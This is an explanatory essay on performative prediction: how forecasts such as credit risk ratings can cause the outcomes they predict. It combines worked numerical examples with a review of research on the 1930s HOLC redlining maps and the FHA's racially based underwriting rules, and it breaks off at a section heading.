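# When predictions reshape the world they predict: redlining, credit scores and AI forecasts

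## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A performative prediction affects the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A navigation service that reports a quiet road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. Economists and sociologists have written about such effects since at least the 1920s. Machine learning researchers mostly ignored them until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject its name and a mathematical form. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so.

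A forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because a bank lends out most of what its depositors bring in and cannot repay all of them on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton built his classic account, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), on this case. He imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumor of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the next day the bank really is insolvent. Merton adds that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Similarly, people who read an ordinary weather forecast may carry umbrellas, but this doesn't change the weather.

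A self-fulfilling prediction, like the bank rumor, makes its own outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. A hospital's warning that a patient will soon be readmitted is often self-defeating, because it prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Whether a forecast concerns nature or society is only a rough guide to whether it can affect its own outcome, since climate forecasts shape policy and policy shapes the climate. The effect depends on a chain of events, which the philosophical study *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* breaks into steps: someone finds the prediction credible and acts on it, the action affects the thing predicted, and the outcome comes about for that reason.

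Merton required the prediction to be false at the start, and he worried most that once it came true, the person who made it would cite events as proof of having been right all along. His main example was the exclusion of Black workers by white unionists of his day, who said Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and out of work after the First World War, thousands of Black workers did take jobs with employers whose regular workers were on strike, and the unionists treated this as evidence for their claim. Merton countered that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black members. His test was to change the action and see whether the predicted behavior continues. It is a good test, but the comparison is loose because unions that admitted Black workers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

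### Morgenstern's objection and the reply of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting was impossible because people react to forecasts. He claimed that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*).

Morgenstern illustrated this problem with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting at Dover, he gets off the train at an earlier station. Moriarty can foresee this and wait there instead, so Holmes should ride on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought that adding more people only made the problem worse.

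In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction will come true despite its own effect. They studied prices. Suppose a forecaster announces a high price for wheat. Farmers plant a lot and the price turns out low, while a low forecast has the opposite effect. Somewhere in between is a price that, once announced, leads farmers to plant just the amount that produces it. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog.

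A prediction that affects its own outcome can still be correct, and at least one such prediction exists whenever the outcome responds continuously, meaning without jumps. To prove this, let p be the published prediction, a number between 0 and 1, and let the response function R(p) be the outcome rate that results from publishing it. Since the outcome rate also lies between 0 and 1, the difference R(p) − p is zero or higher at p = 0 and zero or lower at p = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. That p is called a fixed point, where p = R(p) and the prediction is correct once its own effect is counted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, present the proof as a drawing exercise, in which any line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

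This refutes the claim that a public forecast must fail, but the argument proves only that a correct forecast exists. It gives no way to find one, and there may be several. It also requires continuity, which is missing in Holmes's case because he must choose one station or the other. The result can also fail in richer models of an economy. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

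### Correct forecasts of avoidable defaults

A loan example with invented numbers shows what a fixed point can hide. A lender predicts a default rate p for a group of borrowers and sets their interest rate to match. If the lender thought them riskless and charged the lowest rate, 5% would default anyway. Each extra point of predicted risk raises the interest rate by enough to add half a point of default. The response function is therefore

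R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p.

The lender first forecasts a default rate of 5%, the rate it saw when everybody paid the lowest interest. It charges interest for a 5% risk, and 7.5% of the borrowers default. An analyst notices the underestimate and refits the model to 7.5%, and then 8.75% default. The next two rounds bring default rates of 9.375% and about 9.7%. The rate keeps approaching 10%, and the remaining gap halves each round. A forecast of 10% would produce a default rate of 10%, because 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

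The forecast is now exactly right, but it caused half of the defaults. Of every ten borrowers who default, five would have done so even at the lowest interest rate, and the other five default because the lender charged them more for the predicted risk. The lender can't see this in its current records, because everyone in them paid the higher rate. It could find a clue in the earlier rounds, where defaults rose whenever the forecast did. But an analyst who assumes that borrowers are getting worse will read those rounds as a run of bad years and treat each one as a reason to raise the forecast again.

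Suppose another lender, instead of adjusting interest rates by degrees, refuses to lend in any area with a predicted default rate of 15% or more. Withholding credit from whole neighborhoods is called redlining, and historically lenders did it because of who lived there. In a refused area, owners cannot refinance and would-be buyers cannot borrow, so prices fall and 20% of existing mortgages end in default, compared with 8% in an area where the lender still lends. If the lender predicts 20% for one area and 8% for an identical one, both predictions come true because it refuses to lend only in the first.

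Here R has two fixed points, and which one an area reaches depends on the lender's first guess. An area that the lender puts at 14% gets loans, defaults at 8%, and has a forecast of 8% from then on. An area that it puts at 16% gets no loans and defaults at 20%. A two-point difference in the first guess has become a twelve-point difference in default rates. Refitting the model to new data doesn't change these forecasts, because the data match them in both areas. Someone who complains about the forecast for the refused area will be told, correctly, that it was accurate. The model's record even makes it seem able to tell risky areas from safe ones, although the areas were equally risky to begin with.

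A threshold can also have the opposite effect, so that a high forecast lowers the risk and no forecast is correct, as in Holmes's case. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is 15% or more, and that 8% of pupils drop out with the help and 20% without it. Any forecast of 15% or more then leads to a dropout rate of 8%, and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 20%.

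The school can solve this problem by choosing its forecasts at random, much as players in game theory randomize their moves. It could tell 42% of these pupils, chosen by lot, that their risk is 15%, and the rest that it is 14.9%. The first group gets help and the second does not, and overall 15% drop out. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that randomizing works in general, however abruptly outcomes respond to forecasts. He uses a learning algorithm that stays calibrated (its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies) even when an adversary picks the outcomes after seeing each forecast. The algorithm therefore also stays calibrated when people react to forecasts, since their reactions can be no worse than an adversary's choices. The forecaster runs it on n cases, saves every version of the model produced along the way, and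 picks one at random for each new person. The miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

So correct public forecasts, in this sense, always exist and are easy to find. But Perdomo's second result shows that they can be useless. He constructs an event that occurs one percentage point more often than announced when the forecast is 50% or less, and slightly less often when the forecast is higher. The calibrated solution is to mix forecasts of 50% with forecasts slightly above it. These forecasts closely match the observed frequencies, but their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could achieve in this setting. A forecaster who always announced 0% would see the event happen 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01, and always announcing 100% does equally well. This suggests that calibration, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had asked for, is too weak a standard.

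### Stable models and optimal models

A modern credit model issues a separate forecast for each applicant, based on features such as income and existing debts. To cover that case, Perdomo and colleagues replace the response function with a distribution map, which assigns each possible model θ the data D(θ) that people generate once that model is in use. The data include both their features and their outcomes. Deploying the same model always yields the same data, regardless of what came before. This assumption suits traffic forecasting better than lending in a neighborhood that has gone without mortgages for twenty years.

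A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Anyone who collects new data while a stable model is in use and refits it will get the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. The 10% forecast in the first loan example is stable, as are both forecasts in the redlining example.

Companies already refit their models routinely when accuracy slips, so it matters whether the habit leads anywhere. The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* gives a condition with three quantities in it:

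- ε, the sensitivity of the data: how far the distribution moves, at most, per unit of change in the model. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least amount of shifting that turns one into the other.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss: how sharply the error rises, at the least, as the model moves away from the best fit.
- β, the smoothness of the loss: how strongly the slope of the error reacts, at most, to a change in the data or the model.

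If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by εβ/γ or less. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires the slope of R to stay between −1 and 1. The slope in the loan example is 0.5, which is why the gap halved each time. If borrowers were three times as sensitive, with R(p) = 1.5p − 0.05, the fixed point would still be 10%, but a lender who started at 11% would see 11.5% default, then 12.25%, and move away from the fixed point faster and faster. One who started at 9% would drift down toward zero. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never settles. The condition also excludes every threshold rule, because a jump is infinitely steep, and many lenders, schools and hospitals apply thresholds to their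 forecasts.

Stability concerns only the data at hand. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error after deployment of all the models that could have been deployed, each judged on the data it would have produced. The loan example shows how much a stable model and an optimal one can differ. With R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, the expected squared error after deployment is 0.05 + 0.4p.

| Forecast | Resulting default rate | Squared error after deployment |
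|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 0.07 |
| 10% (stable) | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.13 |

The 10% forecast is the only correct one in the table, but the 0% forecast has little more than half its error. The 0% forecast is wrong, since 5% of the borrowers default, but it keeps interest low, and a population with few defaults is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models cannot be too far apart when the data are not very sensitive to the model. This guarantee can be loose. In this example it allows a gap of 50 percentage points, while the actual gap is 10.

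Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways in which a new model can come to have a small error. Write φ for the model in use, θ for its replacement, and Risk(θ, D) for the average error of θ on data D. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on the world as it stands. Reducing it is learning, the usual aim of statistics. The bracket is the change in error that comes from changing the world, and reducing error this way is steering. Suppose the lender replaces the forecast of 10% with 0%. On existing borrowers the new forecast is worse, with an error of 0.10 instead of 0.09. But defaults then drop from 10% to 5%, which cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.05, so the whole improvement on the original 0.09 comes from steering.

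In this case the steering helps borrowers, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that. In Perdomo's constructed example, forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally well, so squared error gives no reason to prefer either, even if the event is a default or a death. Steering can also reward exaggeration. *Performative Prediction* includes a biased coin whose bias shifts toward whatever the forecaster announces. With one choice of strengths, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if forecasts had no effect, and the stable forecast is 75%. The forecast with the least error is 83%, although heads then come up only 77% of the time. Overstating the odds reduces the error because it makes the coin more predictable. For the same reason, proper scoring rules, the payment schemes that make honesty a forecaster's best policy, no longer guarantee that it is best once the forecast can affect the outcome.

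Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy a potentially "paradoxical notion" when predictions influence outcomes. They point out that the loss function can reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are good. A company's ability to steer outcomes depends on its performative power, meaning how far it can change people's behavior or features by changing its predictions.

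### Outcomes, records and features

The term "feedback loop" commonly covers at least three mechanisms by which a prediction can change what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, lists them separately. Lending can involve all three at once.

A prediction may change the outcome itself, as when a lender predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate, which pushes the borrower into default. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, treat the forecast in this case as a cause of the outcome, alongside the person's features. The features themselves stay the same. For example, a forecast of heart disease doesn't change a patient's age or smoking history, but it may change their treatment and therefore their chance of disease.

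A prediction may also change which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants because its model puts their risk of default at 20%, when only 8% of them would have defaulted. These applicants never got the loan, so nobody can observe whether they would have repaid it, a problem the technical literature calls "selective labels". The model's next version is trained only on the other 700, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely. In the redlining example, by contrast, refusal actually raised defaults on existing mortgages. A single refusal can have both effects. A prediction can also distort how an outcome is measured. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and therefore marks the essay generously, so the grade matches the prediction even though the pupil has learned nothing extra.

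Finally, people may change their features in response to the model, which researchers study as strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with a public credit dataset. Their simulated applicants adjusted whatever features they could, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to the current model, and the lender then retrained it. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small but diverged when they were large. The simulation assumed that the adjustments didn't change an applicant's true chance of default. That assumption is standard in this literature but strong, since a person who pays off a credit card to raise a score may well become a safer borrower.

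The distinction matters because the remedies and warning signs differ. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a lender can in principle deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate it might charge, but they consider strategic changes to features harder to fix. Even with both problems solved, the lender would still need repayment data on people it normally turns away to learn the missing outcomes. Applicants who game a model tend to make it visibly less accurate, which prompts an investigation. Repayment records don't show which applicants were wrongly refused, and a self-fulfilling forecast can make the model look better than it is.

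## The Home Owners' Loan Corporation maps

Between 1935 and 1940, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency, drew maps of 239 cities that are now the best-known neighborhood risk ratings in American history. Green marked the areas where mortgages seemed safest, and red the areas where they seemed riskiest. The urban writer Jane Jacobs wrote, "Credit blacklisting maps are accurate prophecies because they are self-fulfilling prophecies." Krimmel (2017) took up this claim as a hypothesis. The red areas did fare badly over the following decades, but researchers still disagree about whether the maps contributed.

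### How HOLC graded neighborhoods

The federal government set up HOLC in June 1933, when about 40% of home borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. HOLC bought more than a million troubled mortgages from lenders and gave the borrowers new 15-year loans on easier terms. By 1936 it held about a tenth of the country's non-farm mortgages, so a further fall in house prices would have caused the government large losses. In September 1935 it began surveying local housing markets to help it manage and sell its foreclosed homes and to help the savings and loan industry recover.

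The grades came largely from local brokers, appraisers and lenders, as Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues describe in *The HOLC Maps* (2023). HOLC's field agents usually consulted between 4 and 12 of them in a city. In Cleveland, 19 realtors helped inspect neighborhoods and describe 189 areas, and a smaller group then checked the whole map. That group included the president of the city's real estate board, the city planning commissioner and officials from two savings and loan leagues.

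The agent filled in a form for each area, recording the age and condition of the houses, prices and rents, the residents' jobs and incomes, the share of Black and foreign-born residents, any "infiltration" by such groups, and how easily a buyer could get a mortgage. The agent also had to forecast whether the area would become more or less desirable over the next 10 to 15 years.

The area then received one of four grades. An A area (green) was new and well planned, and lenders there would advance up to 75 or 80% of a house's appraised value. A B area (blue) was "like a 1935 automobile", still good but no longer what people with money were buying. C areas (yellow) had aging houses, lapsing deed restrictions or "infiltration of a lower grade population". In D areas (red) these things had "already happened", and some lenders refused to lend there. According to HOLC's notes to the maps, lenders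 could still make good mortgages in C and D areas, though on different terms.

By these definitions, red described a decline that had mostly taken place, and yellow described one in progress. The forecasts on the forms fit this pattern, at least in the nine large northern cities that Fishback and colleagues studied, where the consultants expected a clear downward trend in 62% of C (yellow) areas and 56% of D (red) areas. Yellow was at least as much a prediction of decline as red, although public discussion of the maps is almost entirely about the red areas.

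HOLC graders openly considered race. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps* (2021), quote the form for a D area in Tacoma, Washington. According to the form, the area might have been graded "low yellow" if not for the Black residents and "low class Foreign families" who lived there. In the cities that Fishback and colleagues studied, more than 97% of Black residents lived in areas that HOLC later colored red. But 82% of the people in those areas were white, and about half of all white residents lived in them.

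Fishback and colleagues tested whether those Black neighborhoods would have been yellow or blue if their residents had been white. They built an index of economic distress from 1930 census figures such as rents, house prices and occupations, leaving out the share of Black residents. If the consultants had marked down Black neighborhoods that were otherwise sound, the red areas with many Black residents should look better off on this index than the other red areas, but they looked worse off.

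Fishback and colleagues also found an unusual cluster of Black households just inside the red boundaries, a sign that race influenced where some lines ran. But moving every boundary between C and D areas 100 meters into the D side would have changed the grade of only about a fifth of the Black households in D areas. They conclude that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in red areas. They attribute the rest to the neighborhoods' poverty, crowding and decay, which resulted from decades of discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing. Race decided the color for the families in Tacoma, but most Black families in the big northern cities lived so deep inside poor districts that the color would have been red anyway.

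### Neighbors on either side of a line

Red areas were already poorer than yellow ones, so their later decline does not prove that the maps had an effect. Aaronson and colleagues therefore compared people who lived on opposite sides of the same boundary, within a quarter mile of it. These neighbors have similar access to jobs, shops and public transportation. The study covers 149 cities and uses census data from 1910 to 2010.

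Even this close to the line, the two sides were already diverging before HOLC drew its maps. Where a C area met a D area, the Black share of residents was 3 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 6 or 7 points higher in 1930. To estimate how much the gap would have grown without the maps, Aaronson and colleagues laid a half-mile grid over each city and kept the grid lines that did not coincide with an HOLC boundary. They gave the most weight to lines whose two sides had differed in the same way, and had been diverging at the same pace, as the two sides of a real boundary.

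After 1930, the gap in the Black share kept growing at the real boundaries, reaching 11 percentage points in 1970, while the gap at the stand-ins had closed by about 1960. House values were about 16% lower on the D side of the real boundaries in 1930 and 27% lower in 1980, but the gap at the stand-ins had vanished by 1950. Homeownership stayed 3 to 4 points lower on the D side of the real boundaries until 1980, while the gap at the stand-ins closed.

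About half of the estimated effect on racial makeup thus comes from gaps that closed at lines HOLC never drew, so the estimate depends heavily on these stand-ins. If a grid line gets a high weight because its two sides happened to differ in 1930, that gap may later shrink for reasons unrelated to mortgages. The data also get coarser in 1950, when researchers have to switch from individual addresses to census tracts, which can straddle a line. Aaronson and colleagues reran the analysis with tracts in every year and still found much larger gaps between 1950 and 1980 than before the maps.

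For their second comparison, Aaronson and colleagues used only boundaries that HOLC actually drew, selecting the half that looked least likely given the earlier census data. HOLC had to close each outline somewhere, and some boundaries probably followed a convenient street with little difference between its two sides. At the selected boundaries between C and D areas, there was almost no racial gap in 1910, 1920 or 1930. By 1970 the Black share was 9 percentage points higher on the D side. This is close to a real case of the redlining example, in which two identical areas diverge only because a lender puts them on different sides of a threshold.

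Hardly any Black people lived on either side of the boundaries between B and C areas in 1930, but by 1970 the Black share was more than 8 points higher on the yellow (C) side. The effect on housing was larger and lasted longer than at the red boundaries. In 2010, homeownership was still about 7 points lower on the yellow side, and house values were 7.5% lower. (At the boundaries that HOLC was least likely to draw, the ownership gap was half as large.) Aaronson and colleagues call this "yellow-lining" and offer several explanations without settling on one. Perhaps lenders were already so wary of the areas that became red that a low grade could do little further harm there, while they learned something new from a yellow grade.

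Under the proposed explanation for how a low grade leads to decline, the grade first reduces the number of buyers and lowers prices, as in the redlining example. Owners then have little reason to maintain houses that are worth less than they would cost to rebuild, and rented houses, which tend to wear out faster, replace owner-occupied ones. Some Black families who could not get a mortgage bought on contract instead, at higher interest, and could lose everything they had paid if they missed one installment. Consistent with this explanation, Krimmel found that the number of housing units fell by 20% on the D side relative to the C side between 1940 and 1970.

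Aaronson and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference between whole neighborhoods the maps could explain from 1950 to 1980.

| Difference between neighborhoods, 1950–1980 | Share attributed to the maps |
|---|---|
| Black share of residents, D against C | 15–30% |
| Homeownership, D against C | 15–30% |
| House values, D against C | 40% |
| Homeownership and house values, C against B | about half |

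These rough calculations assume that the effect within a quarter of a mile of a boundary also holds in the middle of a neighborhood. Many of the gaps began to shrink after 1970, around the time Congress outlawed discrimination in housing and credit. For the years since 1980, the maps account for 0 to 20% of each difference.

### Who saw the maps

Fishback and colleagues dispute the idea that HOLC redlined American cities, on the grounds that lenders can't act on maps they have never seen. HOLC itself had made about 90% of its loans before it began mapping, so the maps could directly affect only how it disposed of some 200,000 foreclosed homes. Its loans had gone to areas it would later color red. Amy Hillier found that 60% of HOLC's loans in Philadelphia were in neighborhoods later graded D. Nationwide, Black households held 4.5% of HOLC's mortgages in 1940, the same as their share of homeowners,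 but only 2.6% of other lenders' mortgages. HOLC also charged Black and white borrowers the same interest.

HOLC also did not give its maps to private lenders. It made six copies of each full city report, and the summaries it released to outsiders starting in 1938 contained no maps. The National Archives' guide to the records states that "none of these maps have ever been given to private interests". Some details probably leaked, since HOLC officials occasionally showed a map during a talk.

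Fishback and colleagues argue that the maps mostly recorded distress that was already there. In 1930, at least five years before HOLC drew its first map, house prices were 9% lower on the D side of a future boundary than on the C side, and residents' incomes were lower too. The consultants' forecasts also matched the changes of the 1930s, when house values in areas with an upward forecast outgrew those in areas with a downward one by 46%. This is weaker evidence of foresight because the maps of these cities date from 1937 to 1940, when the consultants had already seen most of the decade.

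Still, people who knew a city street by street may well have seen things that a census does not record. Fishback and colleagues use this point against the stand-in lines. Suppose two lines looked alike in the census, but the consultants knew that only one separated a declining neighborhood from a stable one. They would have drawn their boundary there and ignored the other line. The gap would then have grown at their boundary but not at the other line, even without a map.

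Aaronson and colleagues respond to the argument about secrecy by saying that HOLC's grading method spread even where its maps did not. They draw on the historian Louis Lee Woods, who traced how the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, HOLC's parent agency, taught the method to the industry it regulated. The board sent about 6,000 subscribers a monthly journal with detailed articles on neighborhood appraisal. It gave lenders simple instructions for making their own security maps with the same four categories, and according to Woods, it required such a map as part of a lender's financial records. People in the industry had also helped grade the cities. Eight of the 14 reviewers of the Cleveland map came from local lenders or appraisal firms, and they could probably remember its grades without a copy.

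The evidence that lenders used HOLC's own maps is thinner. A Chicago real estate official wrote to the head of the survey that he hoped "to 'borrow' a map from your portfolio when you are not looking", which suggests that people in the trade wanted the maps and that they were hard to get.

### Towns too small to map

HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 residents. A town of 38,000 had no map, but its brokers, lenders and poor districts were much like those of a town of 42,000. Researchers can compare such towns without deciding whether the consultants drew their lines in the right places.

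Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above the population cutoff with 26 unmapped cities just below it. In 1930, 48% of households in the mapped cities owned their homes, compared with 46% in the unmapped ones. By 1980, the rates were 55% in the mapped cities and 58% in the unmapped ones. House values and rents also grew more slowly in the mapped cities. Aaronson and colleagues found no similar pattern around a population of 25,000, where HOLC's policy did not change.

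A city average mixes areas that a map may have harmed with others that it may have helped. In *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) separated them by estimating which grades HOLC would have given areas in cities it didn't map. They divided every city into hexagons about the size of a block and trained a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a hexagon's HOLC grade from the 1930 census. They then compared red areas in 52 mapped cities of 40,000 to 60,000 people with areas that HOLC would probably have colored red in 49 smaller, unmapped cities.

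The algorithm gave the right grade to 91% of the hexagons that Hynsjö and Perdoni had held back for testing. Its accuracy in the unmapped towns is probably lower, because the test hexagons were scattered among training hexagons from the same cities, and much of the algorithm's success came from data on the surrounding blocks. When it used only each hexagon's own data, it got 68% right. Wrong grades in the unmapped towns would make the comparison less reliable and could make the estimates too high or too low.

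According to this comparison, property values in the red areas of mapped cities were about 8% lower by 1940 than they would have been without a map. In yellow areas they were 5 to 6% lower, and in blue areas they were no different. The Black share of residents in red areas was 1.3 percentage points higher. Homeownership there was 1.2 points lower, though this could be due to chance. White residents of red areas were about 3 points more likely to have moved to another neighborhood if their city had a map, while Black residents were no more likely to have done so. Averaged over all grades, mapped and unmapped cities didn't differ in 1940.

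Nearly all of the damage to property values was in Black neighborhoods, where values in red areas fell by about 12% and homeownership by almost 4 percentage points. Red areas where European immigrants lived had no measurable losses.

The effect on property values lasted until the early 1980s. Hynsjö and Perdoni conclude that the maps have no meaningful effect on American neighborhoods today, although in their own figures homeownership in low-income red areas was still almost 6 percentage points lower in 2010. They find no lasting effect on homeownership for red and yellow areas as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the wide gap that Aaronson and colleagues found around the same cutoff.

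There are reasons for caution about the 8% estimate. It is only about twice its standard error, which just passes the usual test of statistical significance. It would fail that test under Hynsjö and Perdoni's more conservative calculation, which typically makes the standard errors about 40% larger. The census first asked about house values in 1930, so nobody can check whether they were moving in parallel in the two groups of cities beforehand. The effect also appeared quickly. HOLC drew most of its maps in the second half of the 1930s, so the news would have had to reach buyers or lenders within a few years, despite HOLC's secrecy. However, Hynsjö and Perdoni also tried seven false cutoffs between 50,000 and 80,000 residents and found no consistent effect at any of them, which supports the estimate.

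Another weakness of the later estimates is that they can't separate the effects of the maps from those of census data. In 1942 the Census Bureau published block-by-block statistics, including race, for cities of more than 50,000 people. This gave lenders in some of the mapped cities a second tool that lenders in the unmapped towns lacked.

### Cause, record or common practice

Markley (2024), in *Federal 'redlining' maps*, calls the two sides of this dispute "HOLC Culpablism" and "HOLC Scepticism". Mallach (2024), in *Shifting the Redlining Paradigm*, is near the skeptical extreme. He argues that research has found no evidence of a connection between the maps and present-day disadvantage, and that the later pattern came from white flight and the mass migration of Black Southerners to the cities, at a time when sellers and lenders shut Black buyers out of much of the market.

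If the maps only recorded a decline that was coming anyway, that would explain the gaps of 1930 and Hillier's finding that Philadelphia lenders were already avoiding areas that HOLC later graded D. It could also explain the results for yellow areas. A yellow grade often meant that the consultants expected a neighborhood to lose value and its Black population to grow. If their forecasts were good, yellow areas would have changed more than blue ones even without a map. The unlikely boundaries are harder to explain this way, because the consultants would have had to notice something that didn't show up in three censuses. This account can't explain the difference between mapped and unmapped towns, because migration and white flight reached towns on both sides of the cutoff, yet white residents left red areas faster where there was a map.

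Another possibility is that lenders in each city already agreed on where the bad areas began, and HOLC recorded their opinion. Credit would then have fallen at HOLC's boundaries even if no lender ever saw a map. This explains almost everything that Aaronson and colleagues found at the boundaries, including the yellow ones, and why the gaps shrank once the law forced lenders to change their practices. It also fits what is known about other businesses. Metropolitics' *Before Redlining and Beyond* (2021) describes a 1932 map of Detroit by the Curtis Publishing Company. The company forbade a manager to seek subscribers in districts with mostly "foreign-speaking or colored residents". Hillier and three co-authors argued in 2025 that the market's drive for profit shaped HOLC's maps "rather than vice versa". But lenders in unmapped towns of 35,000 presumably had opinions about neighborhoods too,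 so agreement among lenders can't by itself explain why red areas did worse in the towns with maps.

We would expect that difference only if the maps themselves did harm. But the maps can't explain the gaps of 1930, and anyone who blames them must explain how such closely held maps reached lenders so quickly. The concentration of the damage in Black neighborhoods is also hard to explain, because HOLC used the same red for immigrant districts, and lenders could not tell from the color alone which red areas were Black. If the maps did cause the losses, lenders must have combined them with what they already knew about who lived where, and treated a D grade as a reason to withdraw from Black areas in particular.

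The evidence suggests that the maps mostly recorded existing distress and, in smaller cities, probably made it somewhat worse for about forty years. The large shares in the table come from comparisons across map boundaries, which can't separate the effect of the maps from that of everything else lenders did along the same lines. Aaronson and colleagues partly accept this. They read their estimates as the combined effect of HOLC's maps and those of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, wherever the two coincide. In Chicago, about 82% of residents lived in areas with the same grade on both. The 40% figure for house values is therefore better evidence about grading neighborhoods in general than about one agency's maps. The comparisons between towns do isolate the effect of HOLC's maps, but their results are less certain and may not apply to a city the size of Chicago.

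Jacobs could be right about the prophecy even if few lenders ever saw an HOLC map. If enough lenders expect a neighborhood to decline and refuse to lend there, they can cause the decline, whether they got the idea from a map, a trade journal or each other. The federal government could likewise still be responsible for redlining even if HOLC's maps had no effect. The FHA had begun mapping cities before HOLC did, and *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) shows that from its inception the FHA did not insure mortgages in the low-income neighborhoods where most urban Black Americans lived. Fishback told *Governing* that anyone who uses HOLC's maps to judge federal policy has "the wrong set of maps".

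## The Federal Housing Administration's mortgage insurance rules

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) predicted that neighborhoods would lose value if their racial makeup changed, and it used this prediction to decide which mortgages to insure. Congress created the agency in 1934, partly to revive homebuilding, which had fallen by 90% during the Depression. The FHA insured private lenders' mortgages against default, and in exchange the lenders had to offer lower interest rates, smaller down payments and longer terms than borrowers could usually get. The law allowed it to insure only "economically sound" mortgages and left the agency to define the term.

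The agency soon became large enough to affect the market it was forecasting. According to figures from the historian David Freund, cited in *On the Impact of Federal Housing Policies on Racial Inequality* (Ali, 2022), the FHA accounted for 6% of the non-farm homes started in 1935 and 33% in 1940. A small lender that misjudges a street may lose one good loan, but the same mistake by an insurer of this size can change what the houses there sell for.

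### A forecast for the next twenty-five years

Federal Housing Administration appraisers rated each location on eight features, such as transportation, taxes and the steadiness of the residents' incomes. The agency's *Underwriting Manual* (1938) defines this rating as a prediction of risk over the next 20 to 25 years. For one of the most important features, "Protection from Adverse Influences", appraisers had to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby and predict whether they would move in. According to the manual, neighborhoods usually become less stable and lose value when the race or class of their residents changes. If a location had little or no protection, the appraiser "must not hesitate" to give it a reject rating.

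The rule combines two forecasts. Appraisers had to judge separately for each location whether a group would arrive. The manual then states as a general principle that the group's arrival will lower prices, and gives no figures to support this.

The Federal Housing Administration's 1936 *Underwriting Manual* recommends hills, parks and other barriers as protection against "inharmonious racial groups". The 1938 edition repeats the phrase and warns that a pleasant neighborhood will be less stable if its children have to attend school with "an incompatible racial element".

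In a 1939 study, Homer Hoyt, the FHA's principal housing economist, wrote that "even one nonwhite person" on an otherwise white block "may initiate a period of transition". Fishback and colleagues, who quote him in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, trace such views to his education at the University of Chicago and his years in private real estate. One family can't change a whole block by itself, so the transition must come from how white neighbors and buyers react. Hoyt's forecast was therefore partly about the behavior of people whom the FHA was helping to buy houses elsewhere. Gordon (2005), in *The Creation of Homeownership*, criticizes the agency for treating the change from a white neighborhood with high prices to a Black one with low prices as a "natural" progression.

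Edward Pinto has cautioned against reading too much into these passages, since racial factors take up about a page and a quarter of a manual of more than 500 pages. But even a short passage can affect many borrowers if it allows appraisers to reject loans, and only loan records can show how the FHA applied it. In 1939, critics in the Black press accused the government of "planning ghettos for American Negroes", according to Black Quotidian, an online history based on African-American newspapers. The FHA removed explicit references to race from the manual in 1947, after a long campaign by the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

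### From refused insurance to falling prices

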